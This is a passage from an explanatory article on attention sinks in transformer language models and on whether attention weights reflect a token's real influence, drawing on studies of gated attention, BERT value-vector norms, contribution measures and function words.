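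Training conditions also affect sinks. With a lower learning rate, sinks formed later and were weaker. They disappeared when the model trained on too little data. Stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, raised the share of heads with sinks to 41%, but very strong weight decay eliminated sinks and ruined the model.

### Models without sinks

If attention sinks exist because the weights must sum to one, relaxing that constraint should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid that scores each token separately, and no sinks appeared in models with up to a billion parameters.

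Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax but added a gate to each head. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 calculated from the current token, so it can scale the output to nearly zero when the head has nothing to retrieve. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%.

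The gated models also predicted text better. In a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76. With a simpler gate that uses a single number per head, it fell to 5.79. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the improvement was smaller, from 6.18 to 6.13.

Giving each head its own gate matters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a review of this work, reports that a gate shared by all heads left 30.1% of attention on the first token. This fits the explanation above, because only some heads have something to retrieve at any given word. The review also reports that the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, while the ungated model scored 31.7.

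These gains don't show that sinks are harmful in ordinary transformers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a form of masking that instead makes sinks form earlier. In models with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this masking beat gated attention on most tasks, and models with more sinks generally did better.

Kobyzev and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the standard model with two others. The Differential Transformer subtracts one set of attention weights from another, and their own Integral Transformer averages several sets of logits before the softmax. Both designs moved attention from special tokens and punctuation to the other three groups. The Differential Transformer moved more attention to informative words, but the Integral Transformer was more accurate. Average benchmark accuracy was 47.2% for the standard model, 47.6% for the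 Differential Transformer and 48.9% for the Integral Transformer. In smaller versions, 41% of the Differential Transformer's attention weights on the beginning marker were negative.

### Weight times value

A head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. If the first token has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.06. If "keys" has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1, it adds a vector of length 0.1. "Keys" then has more influence than the first token, even though its weight is a sixth as large. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found a relationship between attention weights and vector lengths in GPT-2 that lets some tokens with low weights have more influence than their weights alone would give them.

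A small value doesn't always cancel a large weight, though. *Attention Word Embedding* (Sonkar, Waters and Baraniuk, 2020) describes a simple non-transformer model trained to predict a missing word from its neighbours. When "playing" is missing from "professor scolded students for playing games", "for" has a weight of 2,190 and a similarity to "playing" of 0.001, while "games" has a weight of 2.3 and a similarity of 0.975. (The weights in this model don't sum to one.) The model multiplies weight by similarity, and both products are about 2.2. Because the similarity is rounded, the product for "for" could be anywhere between 1.1 and 3.3, but even 1.1 is not negligible. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that frequent words like "for" don't affect the prediction.

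### Frequent words in BERT

The best-known evidence on word frequency comes from older studies of BERT, a model that fills in masked words and can see the text on both sides. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base, the 12-layer version, and recorded each token's attention weight and the length of its value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. BERT's special tokens, commas and full stops got large weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. The separator token's weight and vector length had a correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger.

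They then compared both quantities with each word's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most frequent word. A positive correlation means that rarer words have higher values.

| Correlation of frequency rank with | All tokens | Without special tokens, commas and full stops |
|---|---|---|
| attention weight | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| length of the value vector | 0.75 | 0.69 |

BERT reduces the influence of frequent words mainly through their value vectors. Attention weights hardly depend on token frequency overall, although rarer words get slightly more attention when special tokens and punctuation are excluded.

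This pattern fits the first stage of the one-layer theory better than the second. In the balanced cabinet example, the decoder's entries for "the" stay at zero before attention has changed, so "the" contributes nothing however much attention it gets. A short value vector has the same effect. But BERT was trained on a different task from the one in the theory, and frequency is only a rough stand-in for how uninformative a word is.

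A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and layer normalisation to the analysis. They calculated how much of a token's new representation comes from other tokens rather than from the token itself. In BERT-base, that share was 97% when they counted only attention weights and 19% when they included the whole attention block.

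In BERT-base, this context share was higher for frequent words, so rarer words kept more of their own content. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret this as another way of giving frequent words less weight, but the result depends on model size.

| Model | Layers | Correlation of frequency rank with context share |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | −0.71 |
| BERT-base | 12 | −0.54 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | −0.02 |
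| BERT-small | 4 | 0.19 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 0.42 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 0.24 |

In the three smallest models, the correlation has the opposite sign. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that only larger models have enough capacity to learn to give common tokens less weight. The correlation also varies between training runs, and averaged −0.36 across 25 BERT-base models trained from different random starts.

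The follow-up also measures something different from the first study. It looks at how much "the" takes in from its neighbours, whereas the theory is about how much the model takes from "the" when predicting at other positions. The mixed results therefore don't contradict the finding about value vectors, but they don't extend it to other model sizes either.

### Models that predict the next token

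Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested the difference between weight and influence on newer next-token models. Their measure also takes direction into account, since two vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. If $v_t$ is the value vector of token $t$ after the output matrix and $o$ is the sum of all the weighted vectors, the token's contribution is

$$b_t\,\frac{\|v_t\|}{\|o\|}\,\cos(v_t, o).$$

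The contributions add up to one, and a token that works against the overall output has a negative contribution.

One study ranked tokens by several measures in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and checked how much the predictions changed. The study's own measure was the best at identifying the tokens that mattered, and raw attention weight was the worst. The test excluded attention sinks.

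They also calculated how much of the variation in contributions each factor explains in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Factors | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| weight | 8% | 45% |
| weight × relative length | 16% | 58% |
| weight × direction | 61% | 83% |
| relative length × direction | 73% | 2% |

For ordinary tokens, attention weight is a fair but incomplete guide to influence. For the first token, it is almost useless.

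Although the first token doesn't provide a clue to the next word, it does more than hold unused attention. Its value vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, while the others have an average similarity of about +0.2 to one another. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, perplexity rose steadily. They argue that the sink cancels the noise that accumulates when many irrelevant tokens each get a little attention.

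Their study doesn't compare frequent and rare words. The closest test of that in a next-token model is in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, where Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined the first layer of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They split each attention logit into six terms. Some depend on the positions, and others on how well the query token and the contextual token match. Because GPT-2 adds a constant vector to every query, one term depends essentially on the contextual token alone, and it raises or lowers that token's logit for every query.

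In several heads, this term was lower for frequent tokens, with a correlation with frequency of −0.68 in one head and −0.31 in another. This is direct evidence that part of the raw logit is lower for frequent tokens, and the one-layer theory's prediction is also about logits. Counting total attention could miss the effect because "the" fills so many positions.

The stronger correlation may have another explanation. The same head links the pieces of split words, such as "sap" and "iens" in "sapiens". Word pieces are often rare, so a head that links them may give rare tokens more weight whether or not they help predict the next word. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that newer models such as Llama 3 have no constant vector in their queries, so nobody can isolate the same term in those models.

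### Frequent words as clues

All these comparisons use frequency as a proxy for how uninformative a word is, but many frequent words help predict the next one. The next word is likely to be "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The key and the cabinet". The two phrases differ only in "to" and "and", which are among the most frequent words in English.

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, analyzed 186 languages and found that function words are frequent, occur in predictable grammatical surroundings, and tend to mark the edges of phrases. They then trained small GPT-2 models on versions of English Wikipedia with altered function words. They tested the models' grammar on pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and left out test categories in which the critical word is itself a function word. A model is correct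 if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

| Function words in the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 72.7% |
| merged into five, one for each grammatical category | 70.9% |
| each split into ten invented words | 69.7% |
| moved away from the edges of phrases | 69.7% |
| chosen to match only the following word | 67.4% |
| shuffled at random | 67.0% |
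| removed | 60.7% |

The shuffled version is the most useful for separating frequency from information. It has the same number of function words in the same positions, but a reader can no longer tell from the word what kind of phrase follows. Accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with natural text but 6.3 points higher than with no function words, so both the identity of a function word and its position help the model learn grammar. The 6.3-point difference is only a rough estimate of the value of position, because removing the words also shortens the sentences.

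In the model trained on natural text, a few heads, mainly in the third and fourth layers, accounted for most of the attention to function words. Blocking attention to and from these words during the test reduced accuracy, by an amount that varied between runs. Deleting them from the test sentences reduced it more. The blocking experiment doesn't isolate the effect of other words attending to function words, because it also stops function words from attending to other words.

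Given these results, we should expect high weights on some frequent words under the theory. Function words are common in the sense used by Tian and colleagues but can also be predictive, and tokens that are both can gain attention even under the theory's assumptions.

### Which version of the prediction survives?

The prediction that common tokens get less weight fails for raw attention in trained models. In softmax models, around half of all attention can go to the first token, which has little predictive value. When special tokens and punctuation are set aside, a weak correlation in BERT and one part of the attention logit in GPT-2's first layer give some support to a weaker claim, that attention tends to favour rarer words.

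The version about weighted contributions holds up better. In BERT-base, frequent words have short value vectors and don't get extra attention to compensate, so they should add less to the output. However, Kobayashi and colleagues compared frequency with vector length and attention weight separately, not with their product. In next-token models, Cunningham and Muça Cirone showed that sinks have far less influence than their attention weights suggest, but it is still an open question whether the same is true of words like "the".

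No one has yet directly tested either version in a large next-token model. A direct test would have to match informative and uninformative words for how often they co-occur with the query, and measure their contributions as well as their attention weights. If the informative words contributed more but their attention logits were no higher, the model would have learned the preference in its values rather than its attention.
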